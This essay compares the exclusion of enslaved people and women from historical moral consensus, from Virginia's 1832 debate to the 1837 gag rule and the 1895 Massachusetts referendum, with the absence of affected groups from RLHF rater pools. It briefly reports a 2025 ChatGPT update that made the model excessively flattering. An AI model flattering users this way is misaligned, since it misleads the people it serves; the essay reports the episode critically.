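# Exclusion of affected groups from historical moral consensus and from AI rater pools

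## How moral consensus and AI feedback each leave people out

A moral consensus is a view on a moral question that the people whose opinions count regard as settled, even if others don't share it. Enslaved people had almost no say in the consensus that abolitionists attacked, and women had little say in the one that suffragists attacked. AI chatbots now learn what makes a good answer partly from people companies pay to compare answers and partly from users' reactions. These raters and users may also include few or none of the people a moral question most affects.

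Nat Turner's slave rebellion in August 1831 frightened white Virginians, and petitions brought slavery before the Virginia House of Delegates. A committee proposed a resolution that any law for abolition was "inexpedient, for the present," and William Ballard Preston moved to amend it to say the opposite. On January 25, 1832, the delegates refused by 71 votes to 60 to postpone the matter indefinitely, then rejected Preston's amendment by 73 to 58, according to the House journal reproduced in the Nat Turner Project's *General Assembly Vote, January 25, 1832*. No enslaved person voted on the amendment or helped choose the delegates. The constitution of 1830 limited the vote to white property holders, leaseholders and householders who paid taxes, according to Object of History's *Virginia Constitution, Rights of Suffrage (1830)*.

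The 58 did not speak for enslaved people either. Curtis (1997), in *Can These Be the Sons of Their Fathers?*, finds that every abolition plan before the legislature required freed people to leave Virginia, and that the debate turned on property rights rather than human rights. Many of the antislavery delegates owned slaves. The House then took up a further amendment, summarized in the Nat Turner Project's *General Assembly Vote, January 25, 1832 (2)*, which proposed concentrating on removing free black people from the state. It would leave slavery alone until public opinion became more explicit, but enslaved people had no vote with which to express their opinion.

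Suppose an autistic adult asks a chatbot how to think about a recent diagnosis, and one candidate answer includes the line "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart." None of the people comparing it with a plainer answer is disabled, and they may well prefer it because the line sounds friendly. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), a study of ableist language, disabled people and several AI models rated how toxic that same sentence was. Disabled people scored it 9.67, while GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored it 3.80. This gap, among the widest in the study, is between disabled people and a model, not between disabled and non-disabled people. But raters with no disabled colleague would have no way to find out whether their own judgments differed from disabled people's in a similar way.

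### From a comparison to a chatbot's behavior

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing, and it learns to reproduce the ugly parts along with the rest. Developers then commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train the model to produce answers that people judge to be better. The philosopher Steve Coyne divides this process into four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). The details below come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

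1. Annotators, the people whom a developer pays or recruits to judge outputs, compare several answers to the same prompt. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine at a time, so one ranking supplied between 6 and 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer.
2. The developer combines the judgments by some rule of aggregation, such as majority vote or averaging. For InstructGPT there was usually nothing to combine at this point, because to save money only one annotator judged most comparisons.
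3. The developer fits a reward model. This is a separate model that learns from all the comparisons together to give any answer a single score, higher for the kind of answer that annotators preferred.
4. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot toward whatever scores well. InstructGPT went through this step on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all.

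That last number matters for anyone missing from the original group of annotators, because the annotators' preferences are applied to questions none of them saw, including questions about people none of them had in mind. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but it still matters who made them.

Users also supply judgments, by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons or choosing between two answers on the screen. The rater pool is everyone whose judgments a developer uses to train or test a model, so it includes these users as well as the annotators. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some applications use such clicks in training, while others use them only to evaluate models. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update that added a reward signal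 in training, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

AI feedback can replace the people in the first step with another model, which compares the answers, often by following principles that people have written. Anthropic calls its version constitutional AI. The judging model relies on those principles and, as Coyne points out, on the sense of the words it learned from its original training text, so the views of a group missing from human pools are represented only if the principles or that text include them. Companies also combine these methods. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) explains that the company starts from principles in a document called the Model Spec and uses signals from users to teach its models how to apply them. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that post-training aimed at the values in Claude's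 constitution, and that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection," among other tasks. The card's section on these workers covers their pay and working conditions but gives no breakdown of who they are. People outside the companies also don't know how much weight human judgments now carry relative to AI ones; Lambert describes the exact balance in the latest models as unknown. It is therefore uncertain how far a finding about a rater pool applies to a current chatbot.

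### Who the affected group is

The affected group is the people whose interests a given moral question or answer most bears on, so it changes with the question. If a user asks a chatbot whether it would be kind to tell a blind colleague that her fashion sense is amazing "even though you can't see," the affected group is blind people. (Disabled people in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* scored a similar remark 8.40 for toxicity, while Google's Gemini scored it 2.60.) If a user asks whether to move a forgetful father into a care home against his wishes, the affected group is old people whose memories are failing, and a blind 30-year-old annotator is as much an outsider as anyone else in the pool.

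No fixed list of categories can therefore show that a pool is complete. Of InstructGPT's roughly 40 annotators, 19 answered a voluntary survey about themselves. None of the 19 was 65 or older, which suggests that the pool lacked older people to judge the care home question. The survey covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not disability, so it does not show whether the pool included blind people to judge the question about the blind colleague.

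A representative sample, one whose make-up matches a stated population, does not by itself ensure that an affected group is included. If one person in a hundred belongs to the group and a developer picks 40 people at random, about two in three such samples will contain nobody from the group.

### Four ways of being left out

A group can be left out because nobody asks its members, because others outweigh them, because someone removes them for disagreeing, or because they are incapable of taking part. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another.

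Nobody asked enslaved Virginians for their views in 1832, even though black Virginians outnumbered white ones by 81,000 in the counties east of the Blue Ridge, by the figures that Curtis cites. Similarly, a group may have no members in an AI rater pool, as may have been the case with people over 65 for InstructGPT. A group can also be left out earlier, when prompts are collected. Most of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model came from OpenAI's customers, and Ouyang and colleagues report that for most of the project the company admitted customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Concerns that did not occur to those customers were therefore less likely to reach the annotators.

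Less affluent residents of western Virginia, by contrast, were an outnumbered group, one that takes part but whose judgments others outweigh. At the constitutional convention of 1829–30 they contended with eastern land and slave owners over suffrage and representation, but wealthy tidewater planters dominated the state's politics. According to Object of History, the westerners got a compromise that loosened the property requirement for voting, though the state did not drop the requirement until 1851. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a similar problem in current AI practice, objecting that developers average conflicting preferences into one reward model and so erase them. Recruiting more disabled annotators will do little for disabled people if their judgments are then averaged away. Ouyang and colleagues recognized this difficulty in 2022 and suggested that where a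 text disproportionately affects a minority group, developers might give more weight to annotators from that group. Their own annotators agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, but the team collected one judgment per comparison and so could not see where most of the disagreements lay.

People can be removed for disagreeing only if they were included in the first place, so enslaved Virginians are not a real example. The closest case in the same debate is an attempt to exclude people who petitioned on their behalf. In December 1831 the delegate William Goode moved to reject an antislavery petition from the Quakers, arguing that talk of emancipation would encourage further rebellion. Twenty-seven other delegates supported him, but the motion failed. In AI, filtering for agreement tends to look like quality control. Candidates for labeling work on InstructGPT, for example,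 faced a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement with the researchers' own labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, dropped highly inconsistent annotators from existing data and found that the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Inconsistency is different from disagreement, and there may be good reason to screen for it, but the result suggests how much the choice of annotators can affect the verdict.

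Some of those affected could never take part. The 1832 vote also affected children not yet born, because Virginia law gave a child the status of its mother. Infants, animals and future people likewise cannot rate a chatbot's answers about sleep training, battery cages or the burial of nuclear waste. Better recruitment of raters cannot change this, so someone else has to judge on their behalf and may do it badly.

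### Where the comparison breaks down

Law and force kept enslaved people out of the Virginia House, whereas recruitment and cost shape rater pools. OpenAI hired its InstructGPT annotators through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and kept the team small so that researchers could talk to everyone on it. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at around $500,000, which is one reason many newcomers use AI feedback instead. OpenAI's researchers also did not defend the omission as right. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a paper from an earlier OpenAI project, that people from the groups a technology affects should help to define good behavior and that developers should hire them as annotators. Two years later, the InstructGPT team reported that it could not choose contractors by demographic criteria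 for legal reasons, presumably to do with employment discrimination. It instead asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. This is a weak substitute, because people who feel comfortable identifying such speech can still misjudge it.

The judges' motives differ too. A Virginia delegate who owned slaves stood to lose property by his vote, whereas an annotator who prefers the cheerful line about autism gains nothing by it and has most likely never heard how it sounds to an autistic person. That ignorance should be easier to correct than a financial interest. The stakes were also much higher in Virginia, where the House was deciding whether hundreds of thousands of people would remain property. One chatbot answer decides very little, though a chatbot repeats the same patterns in its answers to a great many users.

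Annotators also lack a legislature's power, because developers can overrule them. Coyne distinguishes three roles they might have: extending the developers' own judgment to cases the developers have no time for, supplying evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, and holding some authority to decide. Developers have no reason to defer to annotators in the first role, and Coyne places InstructGPT mainly there, since its makers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study." Only annotators with authority resemble what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature," which requires a random or representative pool and a company that agrees to be bound by its decisions. The parallel with the House of Delegates is thus weakest where developers keep the most control, and in those cases it makes more sense to ask who wrote the instructions.

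Users' ratings don't bind a company either. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update after ChatGPT became excessively flattering. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes, including a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main reward signal. The power to overrule raters lets a company write a principle that protects people missing from its pool, but also lets it discard the judgments of people in the pool.

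A group absent from the rater pool can still have some influence on a chatbot's answers, because those answers also depend on the text the chatbot learned from before annotators rated any of them. That text may include what autistic people have written about autism.

Because of that, and because developers can step in, nobody can infer the harm from the make-up of a pool alone. Establishing it requires evidence on whether affected people are missing from rater pools, whether they judge differently from other people when they do take part, and whether a model trained without their judgments comes out different.

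## The historical record of enslaved people and women outside the consensus

American statutes and debates show how officials excluded enslaved people and women. On a few occasions someone asked for their views, but seldom in conditions that let them answer freely.

### Courts, schools, marriage and the ballot

Under a 1785 Virginia law, Black people could testify only in prosecutions of Black defendants and in civil suits where every party was Black. A white man who beat or robbed a Black person had little to fear from a court if only Black people had seen him do it. Some free states had similar laws. From 1807 until 1849, Ohio barred Black testimony in any case with a white party. In *People v. Hall* (1854), California's supreme court overturned a white man's murder conviction because it rested on Chinese witnesses, whom the chief justice placed among the peoples that state law already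 barred from testifying. Because of these bans, anyone who searched court records to learn how masters treated the people they owned would find mostly white accounts.

Southern lawmakers tried to stop enslaved people from reading as well. Georgia's legislature acted in December 1829, soon after copies of an antislavery *Appeal* by David Walker, a free Black Bostonian, turned up in Savannah. The next year North Carolina made it a crime to teach an enslaved person to read or write, with an exception for arithmetic. A white person who broke the law risked a fine of at least $100, and an enslaved person risked a whipping. Legislators wrote in the preamble that such teaching tended "to excite dissatisfaction in their minds" and so to produce rebellion. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with slaveholders' claim that enslaved people were content.

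Under coverture, a doctrine American states inherited from English common law, a wife had no legal existence apart from her husband. She generally could not make a contract, sue in her own name or keep her wages. States loosened the doctrine bit by bit. Mississippi's act of 1839, among the first, dealt largely with slaves. It strengthened wives' property rights by securing their ownership of enslaved people against their husbands' creditors.

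In New Jersey, coverture also decided which women could vote. The state constitution of 1776 gave the vote to all inhabitants worth £50, and some widows, single women and free Black residents voted. Wives generally could not, because the law treated their property as their husbands'. In 1807 the legislature restricted the vote to white men who paid taxes. The federal Constitution did not bar states from denying the vote by race until 1870 or by sex until 1920, and Southern states evaded the 1870 amendment for decades.

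Enslaved people in many states had one limited legal option, which was to sue for freedom. They usually argued that a maternal ancestor had been free or that a master had taken them to live on free soil. Researchers have found records of nearly 300 such cases in St. Louis between 1807 and 1860, and of nearly 500 in Washington. Charlotte Dupuy sued Henry Clay, then secretary of state, in 1829. The court made Clay leave her in the capital during the case, but she lost, and Clay freed her only about ten years later. Courts in these suits decided whether a master held a particular person lawfully, not whether anyone should hold slaves, and slaveholders tended to see the suits as supporting the system.

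Legislators also interfered with who heard the suits. Maryland moved them in 1796 to county courts, where local planters had more influence, and both Maryland and Virginia barred people with known antislavery sympathies from the juries. The jury ban is closer to screening annotators for agreement than anything in Virginia's 1832 debate, because it removed otherwise qualified jurors for their likely verdict.

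### Petitions and the gag rule

People could petition without a lawyer or the right to vote. In January 1773 a man who signed only as Felix petitioned the governor and legislature of Massachusetts on behalf of the colony's enslaved people. No record of a reply from the legislature survives.

The American Anti-Slavery Society began a petition drive in 1834, aimed mainly at slavery in the District of Columbia, which Congress governed directly. The National Archives' *Struggles over Slavery* puts the number of petitions in 1837–38 at more than 130,000, though other accounts give that figure for signatures. On May 26, 1836, the House of Representatives voted 117 to 68 for the gag rule, which automatically set aside all petitions about slavery without printing them or sending them to a committee. When John Quincy Adams, a former president then representing a Massachusetts district, tried to explain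 his vote against it, the chair ruled him out of order. Adams held that anyone, slave or free, could petition Congress and that Congress should at least receive their petitions, according to the National Archives' *Resolution by Representative John Quincy Adams holding the gag rule unconstitutional*.

The House renewed the rule on January 18, 1837. On February 6 Adams presented a petition from 150 Massachusetts women who wanted slavery abolished in the capital. *Gag Rule Controversy* records the debate. Thomas Glascock of Georgia objected to receiving the petition. He professed high regard for petitions from women on proper subjects but suspected that "mischievous and designing men" had put them up to this one. Adams asked the members whether they would treat their own mothers with contempt. The House voted 130 to 60 to shelve the question of whether to receive the petition, which left it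 in Adams's hands. He then produced another, from 228 women of South Weymouth. Even Adams introduced the signers as the wives and daughters of his constituents. When the Speaker would not let him read the petition aloud, the House agreed by 137 to 75 to receive it. This gained the women little, because under the January rule any petition the House received was immediately tabled.

The same day, Adams said he had a paper from 22 people who declared themselves slaves, and asked the Speaker whether it fell under the rule. Waddy Thompson of South Carolina moved to censure him. A substitute motion, quoted in Readex's *An Engine of the Most Diabolical Oppression*, accused Adams of having "given color to the idea that slaves have the right of petition." Contrary to what Thompson assumed, the signers wanted Congress to expel Adams if he kept presenting abolition petitions. In an account excerpted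 by Learning for Justice, Adams wrote that he suspected a master of getting his slaves to sign the paper so that they would appear to be begging Northern members to stop.

The censure failed. On February 11, the day of the speech printed as *Speech of Mr. Vanderpoel, of New York*, the House resolved by 162 votes to 18 that slaves did not have the right of petition that the Constitution secured to the people of the United States. The gag rule had excluded only the subject of slavery, but this resolution excluded enslaved people from petitioning on any subject, even though the petition that prompted it took the slaveholders' side.

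Slave states held roughly 100 of the 242 seats, so at least 60 or so of the 162 votes came from members for free states. The Constitution also counted three-fifths of enslaved people when it apportioned House seats. Although the House refused to hear enslaved people, counting them gave slave states more votes, and members from those states were the most determined not to hear them.

In 1840 the House narrowly adopted, by 114 to 108, a stricter rule against even receiving antislavery petitions. It repealed the gag rule in December 1844 by 108 to 80. White women's petitions could again reach a committee, but the repeal did not give enslaved people a right to petition.

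### Counting heads in South Carolina

On December 20, 1860, a convention in South Carolina voted 169 to 0 to leave the Union, chiefly to protect slavery. White men had elected the delegates, and that year's federal census gives an idea of how many people that election excluded.

The census takers counted 703,708 people in the state, of whom 402,406 were enslaved and 301,302 free. Enslaved people were therefore 57.2 percent of the population and free people 42.8 percent. Suppose that every free resident, including children and the 9,914 free Black residents, held the same view about slavery. It would still have been a minority view unless some enslaved people shared it. If *q* is the share of enslaved people who agreed, the view had majority support only when

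0.428 + 0.572*q* > 0.5

which requires *q* to be above about 0.126. At least one enslaved person in eight would have had to agree with a unanimous free population. Since free people were not in fact unanimous, the real threshold was higher. Slaveholders themselves numbered 26,701, or 3.8 percent of everyone in the state.

The census figures do not measure opinion. Census takers listed most enslaved people by age, sex and color under an owner's name and did not record their own names. The totals include infants too young to have a view on secession, and the 402,406 enslaved people may have disagreed about religion, tariffs or the best way to get free. The figures show only that agreement among everyone whose opinion counted was not evidence of what most South Carolinians thought.

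Better evidence came after the Civil War. Black men in the state voted for the first time in 1867, in an election that produced a constitutional convention with a Black majority. Its constitution of 1868 gave men the vote regardless of race or property and opened public schools to all. Between 1860 and 1868, the outcome changed drastically along with who took part, but military defeat had also altered what was possible. Most white voters stayed away from the 1867 election, hoping low turnout would defeat the convention, so the 1868 delegates are no better a sample of white opinion than the 1860 delegates were of Black opinion.

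### The 1895 referendum in Massachusetts

Officials have rarely counted a group's votes separately in a vote on that group's own rights. Massachusetts did so on November 5, 1895, in a nonbinding referendum on whether women should be able to vote in town and city elections. Women could already vote for school committees, and those qualified to do so could take part.

| | Yes | No | Share in favor |
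|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 86,970 | 186,976 | 31.7% |
| Women | 22,204 | 861 | 96.3% |
| All voters | 109,174 | 187,837 | 36.8% |

Men and women voted very differently, but the combined result in the bottom row barely reflects this because men cast 92 percent of the ballots. It shows that voters opposed the measure by a wide margin, but not how much of the opposition came from men or women. In the terms used for rater pools, women were an outnumbered group.

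Suffragists could reasonably point out that about 96 percent of the women who went to the polls voted yes. Their opponents, who included organized groups of women, focused on those who stayed at home. By the opponents' count, 575,000 women could have voted, so only about 4 percent had turned out. Two decades later, anti-suffragists were still citing 22,204 as the number of Massachusetts women who cared enough to ask for the ballot.

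Neither camp could establish what the women who did not vote thought. Support among women could have been anywhere from 3.9 percent, if all the nonvoters opposed the measure, to 99.9 percent, if all of them favored it. There are reasons not to count the nonvoters as opponents. Men were already at the polls to elect a governor, whereas many women would have had to register specially to answer a question with no legal force. Some anti-suffragists had also urged women who agreed with them to stay away, so the 861 women who voted no are a poor count of opponents. For the same reasons, however, the women who did vote were probably keener on suffrage than the rest.

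The measure would have passed if about 108,000 women, fewer than one in five of those eligible, had voted with the same ratio of yes to no. That assumes the additional voters would have been as one-sided as the first 23,065, which is doubtful. The same problem arises wherever people choose whether to respond, including when chatbot users decide whether to click a rating.

### Interviews with people who had been enslaved

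Between 1936 and 1938 the Federal Writers' Project, a New Deal program that employed out-of-work writers, collected more than 2,300 accounts from people who had lived under slavery. It was by far the largest attempt to record their testimony, but it came some seventy years after slavery ended. The 1860 census had counted nearly 4 million enslaved people, so the project reached the equivalent of about one in 1,700. Someone aged ten at the end of the Civil War was over 80 by the time of the interviews, so most of the accounts are childhood memories from people who lived unusually long.

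Most of the interviewers were white Southerners, and many of the people they questioned were poor, dependent on local white officials or landlords, and living under segregation. The best-known example is from Charleston in 1937. Jessie Butler, a white interviewer, visited a very old woman named Susan Hamlin, who took her for someone from the welfare office. Butler wrote that she did not correct the mistake. Hamlin told her that her former master, a Mr. Fuller, seemed to have acquired his slaves only to be good to them. Augustus Ladson, a Black interviewer, also recorded a woman he called Susan Hamilton, whom historians generally take to be the same person. She told Ladson about families screaming as sellers took their relatives away, and about a master who sold a woman the morning after her wedding.

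The historian Paul Escott found the same pattern in a larger comparison. When he coded the interviews for *Slavery Remembered* (1979), he found that people were more critical of former masters, and less complimentary about the food, when the interviewer was Black. John Blassingame had warned in *Using the Testimony of Ex-Slaves* (1975) that the etiquette of the segregated South influenced what people told white interviewers. George Rawick, who later published many of the interviews, found that project staff in Texas had also altered some of them before sending them to Washington.

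The interviewer's race may not account for the whole difference in Escott's figures, because the project did not assign interviewers at random. Virginia, for example, had a Black team working from the Hampton Institute, so people who spoke to Black interviewers had often lived in different places from those who spoke to white ones, and may have had different experiences of slavery. The Charleston interviews avoid that problem if the two women were the same person, but they then involve only one person, and Hamlin may have been protecting her relief payments as much as deferring to a white visitor. Either motive would make a favorable answer to Butler weak evidence about Fuller. The interviews are still useful, since even accounts given to white interviewers include whippings and sales. But praise for a master is weaker evidence than a complaint, because complaining was riskier.

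### Anderson on power and moral argument

Most people today regard the change of opinion about slavery as a discovery that it was wrong. In her lecture *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asks how anyone can know that without assuming that present opinion is right. She answers by comparing the methods by which people reached their views. Medical researchers trust a double-blind trial more than a doctor's impression because the trial corrects for wishful thinking. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she argues that moral conclusions likewise deserve more confidence when people reach them by methods that correct for the biases that come with power, though those conclusions may still be false.

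Anderson argues that the bias arises because people who can enforce their demands without answering to anyone find it very hard to tell what is right from what they want. Without necessarily lying, they adjust the facts, or the scope of a principle, until the principle no longer requires anything inconvenient of them. Slaveholders argued at length that their slaves were happier and better cared for than Northern wage workers. Anderson replies that a steady stream of people escaped from slavery to the North, while no such stream of free workers went south to become slaves. Enslaved people had little access to print or the courts, but their escapes were evidence about what they could accept, and she thinks morality consists partly in what people can accept.

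Argument did little to change this. Abolitionists invoked the Golden Rule, asking slaveholders whether they would consent to be slaves. One proslavery writer answered that they would not, because they believed themselves fit to govern their own affairs, and that the rule only forbade enslaving people who were equally fit. Both sides accepted the rule but disagreed over the claim that Black people were unfit to govern themselves, and the law had silenced the witnesses best placed to contradict that claim.

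Bias also affected people who opposed slavery. In the 1780s, the French philosopher Condorcet argued for abolishing it gradually, over decades. Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* describes Anderson's reading of his position. Condorcet imagined that freed people would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters, whose cruelty he knew about, could meanwhile teach them to use freedom responsibly. By contrast, he wanted equal rights for women immediately. Anderson sees this difference as a sign of bias, which she attributes to his privilege and his isolation from the people concerned. Condorcet is a more useful comparison for annotators than a planter would be, because he had no plantation to lose and still misjudged people he did not know.

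She calls her remedy contention, meaning protest, disobedience, boycotts and other action that stops the powerful from carrying on as usual, with the oppressed themselves taking part. In her view, contention makes powerful people listen and supplies facts that argument alone could not. For example, by fighting for freedom, Black soldiers undercut the claim that Black people were incapable of it. In the French Caribbean and the American South, according to Tam's summary, unrest led authorities to grant enslaved people rights such as taking Saturday afternoons off and filing formal complaints against abusive masters.

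Anderson's *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* (2015) builds much of this case on American slavery, and critics have objected that one country's history cannot show what moral change always requires. The objection is fair against her stronger statements that the powerful "won't really listen to reason" until they lose the power to routinely enforce their wishes. Legislatures have passed laws to protect animals and small children, for example, even though neither group campaigned for them.

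*The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014), a lecture on labor after emancipation, covers Haiti and Jamaica as well as the United States. Many white abolitionists expected freed people to keep doing plantation work for wages, and saw a preference for small farms and shorter hours as laziness. Freed people resisted those terms, and Anderson concludes that in every case they won more freedom than the abolitionists' own principles would have given them. The lecture adds evidence from more countries but not from other institutions, since all the cases concern Atlantic slavery. Anderson also compares what freed people won with what abolitionists would have set up by themselves, which nobody can observe.

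Britain is the hardest case for Anderson's account. The campaign that ended the British slave trade ran from 1787 to 1807, and most of those who signed its petitions and gave up sugar were white Britons. Tam argues that the campaign cannot be an example of the inquiry Anderson describes, because enslaved people in the colonies took no equal or direct part. Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, both formerly enslaved, wrote and campaigned in Britain with a group called the Sons of Africa. Tam replies that they were a small minority and that Cugoano, who called himself African and wanted to end slavery itself, stood apart from the main movement. Tam also argues that uprisings in the colonies don't explain the breakthrough, because enslaved people had rebelled throughout history.

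Tam also doubts that bias was the obstacle. Tam argues that much of the British public already thought slavery wrong but did nothing because tolerating the trade was a shared national norm, until an appeal to British honor moved them to act. Anderson had cited John Newton, a former slave-ship captain who came to condemn the trade, as someone whose conscience awoke under pressure from abolitionists. Tam points to a disputed argument that Newton changed his mind before the movement began and only spoke up later. The historian Christopher Brown explains the timing differently in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, tying the start of the campaign in the late 1780s to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath.

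These objections weaken the claim that reform needs the oppressed to take a leading part. They do less to weaken the idea that reform without them tends to serve them badly. The 1807 act stopped British ships from carrying captives but did not free anyone already enslaved. Cugoano had called for an end to slavery itself in 1787, but Parliament did not legislate for that until 1833, less than two years after tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans rose in revolt. It then paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, gave the people they had enslaved nothing, and required most of them to keep working for their former masters as "apprentices" until 1838.

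## The argument over whether affected people must be among the judges

People may object to excluding an affected group on grounds of accuracy or legitimacy. The accuracy objection is that judges who leave those people out are more likely to reach the wrong verdict. The legitimacy objection is that the judges had no right to settle the matter for others, even if they settled it well. If the Virginia House of Delegates had voted in 1832 to free every enslaved person in the state and give each family a farm, that would have been far better than what the delegates did, but the freed people could still have objected that nobody asked them where they wanted to live. Anderson's argument that power biases moral judgment mainly supports the accuracy objection.

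Making moral judgments more accurate may not make them more legitimate, and vice versa. A dozen well-informed people might judge accurately without having any right to decide for everyone else, and a fair vote of the whole public might reach a badly wrong answer.

### Assisted dying as a test case

On September 11, 2026, the House of Commons rejected an assisted dying bill for England and Wales by 286 votes to 270 (Evangelicals Now, *MPs vote against assisted suicide bill*). The bill would have let terminally ill adults with mental capacity choose to end their lives (Bone, *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons*, 2026). It did not cover disability as such, but many disabled people expected it to affect them. In its impact assessment, the government acknowledged that they might face "subtle pressure" to choose death, according to Schadenberg, a campaigner against euthanasia relaying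 a Disability News Service report (*British Government Admits Disabled People May Face Assisted Suicide Pressure*, 2026).

Disabled people disagree about legalizing assisted suicide. Not Dead Yet UK, a disability rights group, regards legalization as a deadly form of discrimination in *Opposing Assisted Suicide*. In *Opening statement*, Duckworth (2023) told the Irish parliament that he was one of many disabled people who supported such laws, and that a disability rights organization in Oregon reported no complaints of abuse under that state's law. In a poll of 1,036 disabled people, 79 percent supported assisted dying for terminally ill, mentally competent adults, according to National Secular Society's *Big majority of disabled people support assisted dying for the terminally ill* (2013). Dignity in Dying's *79% of disabled people support a change in the law* acknowledges that the poll's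 sponsor campaigns for legalization. Smith (2011), an opponent of assisted suicide, reports that two years before that article, the disability charity Scope found that 70 percent of disabled people were concerned that a change in the law would put pressure on vulnerable patients.

Each side cites the poll that supports its position, but the two results are compatible. If both percentages applied to the same group, at least 49 percent of that group would have supported the law and also worried about pressure.

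Suppose a man with motor neurone disease, who needs help to eat and wash, asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong of him to want an assisted death. In one candidate answer, the chatbot reassures him that many people would rather die before they lose their dignity. In the other, it explains the law, tells him that people in his position reach different decisions, and asks what care he is getting. Someone who has needed help with washing since childhood may take the remark about dignity as a comment on her own life. Whether a developer needs her among its annotators depends on what they are there to do.

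### What each of Coyne's models requires

If annotators are meant to extend the developers' judgment, they should pick the answer the developers would pick. Coyne argues that developers using this model should choose people likely to agree with them, and would expect the pool to resemble them. Under this model, a disabled annotator who rejects the line about dignity, knowing the developers like it, is doing the job badly. Coyne therefore considers complaints about diversity "simply misplaced" here. A critic would do better to complain about the developers' views or about who the developers are.

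This is a weaker excuse if developers want their chatbot to avoid what is actually harmful, rather than what they think is harmful. Coyne argues that they should then select annotators for their ability to recognize harm. A company that tells annotators to prefer the less harmful answer can't easily defend having no disabled annotators by saying that the annotators work for the company.

Annotators can also supply evidence, and which annotators a developer needs depends on the kind of evidence. For evidence on whether the line on dignity harms disabled people, Coyne wants a diverse pool, because outsiders often can't anticipate the harm. The affected group may need more places than its share of the population. Suppose three in ten disabled annotators would notice a problem in the answer that everyone else would miss. If each notices independently, one disabled annotator gives the developer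 a 30 percent chance of hearing about the problem, five give 83 percent and ten give 97 percent. These chances depend on the number of disabled annotators, not on their share of the pool, but the warning is useless if a majority vote then overrides it.

Condorcet's jury theorem explains why adding more annotators of the usual kind doesn't help. If 41 annotators each have an independent 60 percent chance of being right, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If they all lack some relevant experience, so that each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority is right about 10 percent of the time.

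The evidence may instead be about what a community believes, such as whether the British public would find an answer biased. The raters should then include disabled people in roughly their share of the population, and Coyne recommends reporting the percentage who object rather than a single majority verdict. But if the developer wants to know what disabled people find insulting, the sample should be drawn from disabled people rather than the whole public.

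Under the authority model, annotators' decisions bind the developer because of who the annotators are, whether or not they are right. Coyne thinks this suits political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a side on legalization. The model requires a random or representative sample of the public, in which disabled people may be outvoted. A King's College London survey found that 63 percent of the public favored legalizing assisted dying during the Parliament then sitting and 20 percent opposed it, so disabled opponents would probably be outnumbered. On this model they can demand little more than a say, although Coyne notes that some people think small minorities should have more influence than their numbers give them.

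A company can't give annotators the authority to decide on the public's behalf and also require them to apply its staff's judgments. If it recruits a cross-section of the public and then removes people who disagree with its staff, the remaining annotators represent only the staff. Coyne warns that companies could use such a panel to shift responsibility for harmful answers onto the public while keeping control.

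Coyne advises splitting the annotators' task and using a different pool for each part. For the man's question, a lawyer could check whether an answer gets the law right. If an answer written after the September vote told him he could have an assisted death in England, it would be false, and a disabled annotator would have no special advantage in spotting the error. Disabled people are better placed to judge the remark about dignity. A representative panel could decide whether the chatbot should take a side, and the developers can choose the tone. Coyne admits that this leaves open how to weigh the parts against one another, for instance when the answer disabled people find least insulting is the one the public finds most biased.

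### Why affected people might judge better

Standpoint epistemology is the view that a person's social position affects what they can know, and that disadvantaged people are better placed to know some things. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, imagines a contractor without disabilities redesigning a city block for people with physical disabilities. The contractor is officially the expert, but someone who uses a wheelchair has more evidence about where the block fails. Toole adds that people who are vulnerable to a problem have stronger motives to understand it and may develop better habits of attention.

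It is less obvious that this carries over from curbs to moral questions. Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, argues that it does, starting from a conversation in an English prison where he taught philosophy. A prisoner told him that not being offered a boiled egg in several years was a real injustice. Chamberlain believed him, though he could not fully explain why it was unjust and suspected that the kitchen had sensible reasons. He argues that a slight that would be trivial to an outsider may hurt a great deal when it comes on top of many others, and that only people who have lived with those other slights can tell how much. He also cites evidence that people who don't know anyone with Down syndrome tend to underestimate how good life with it can be.

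Affected people may not be able to explain their objections. Chamberlain takes an example from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women could feel that something was wrong at work without being able to explain what. They worked it out by talking to other women who trusted them from the start. A rating task that counts only objections the annotator can justify would lose judgments of this kind.

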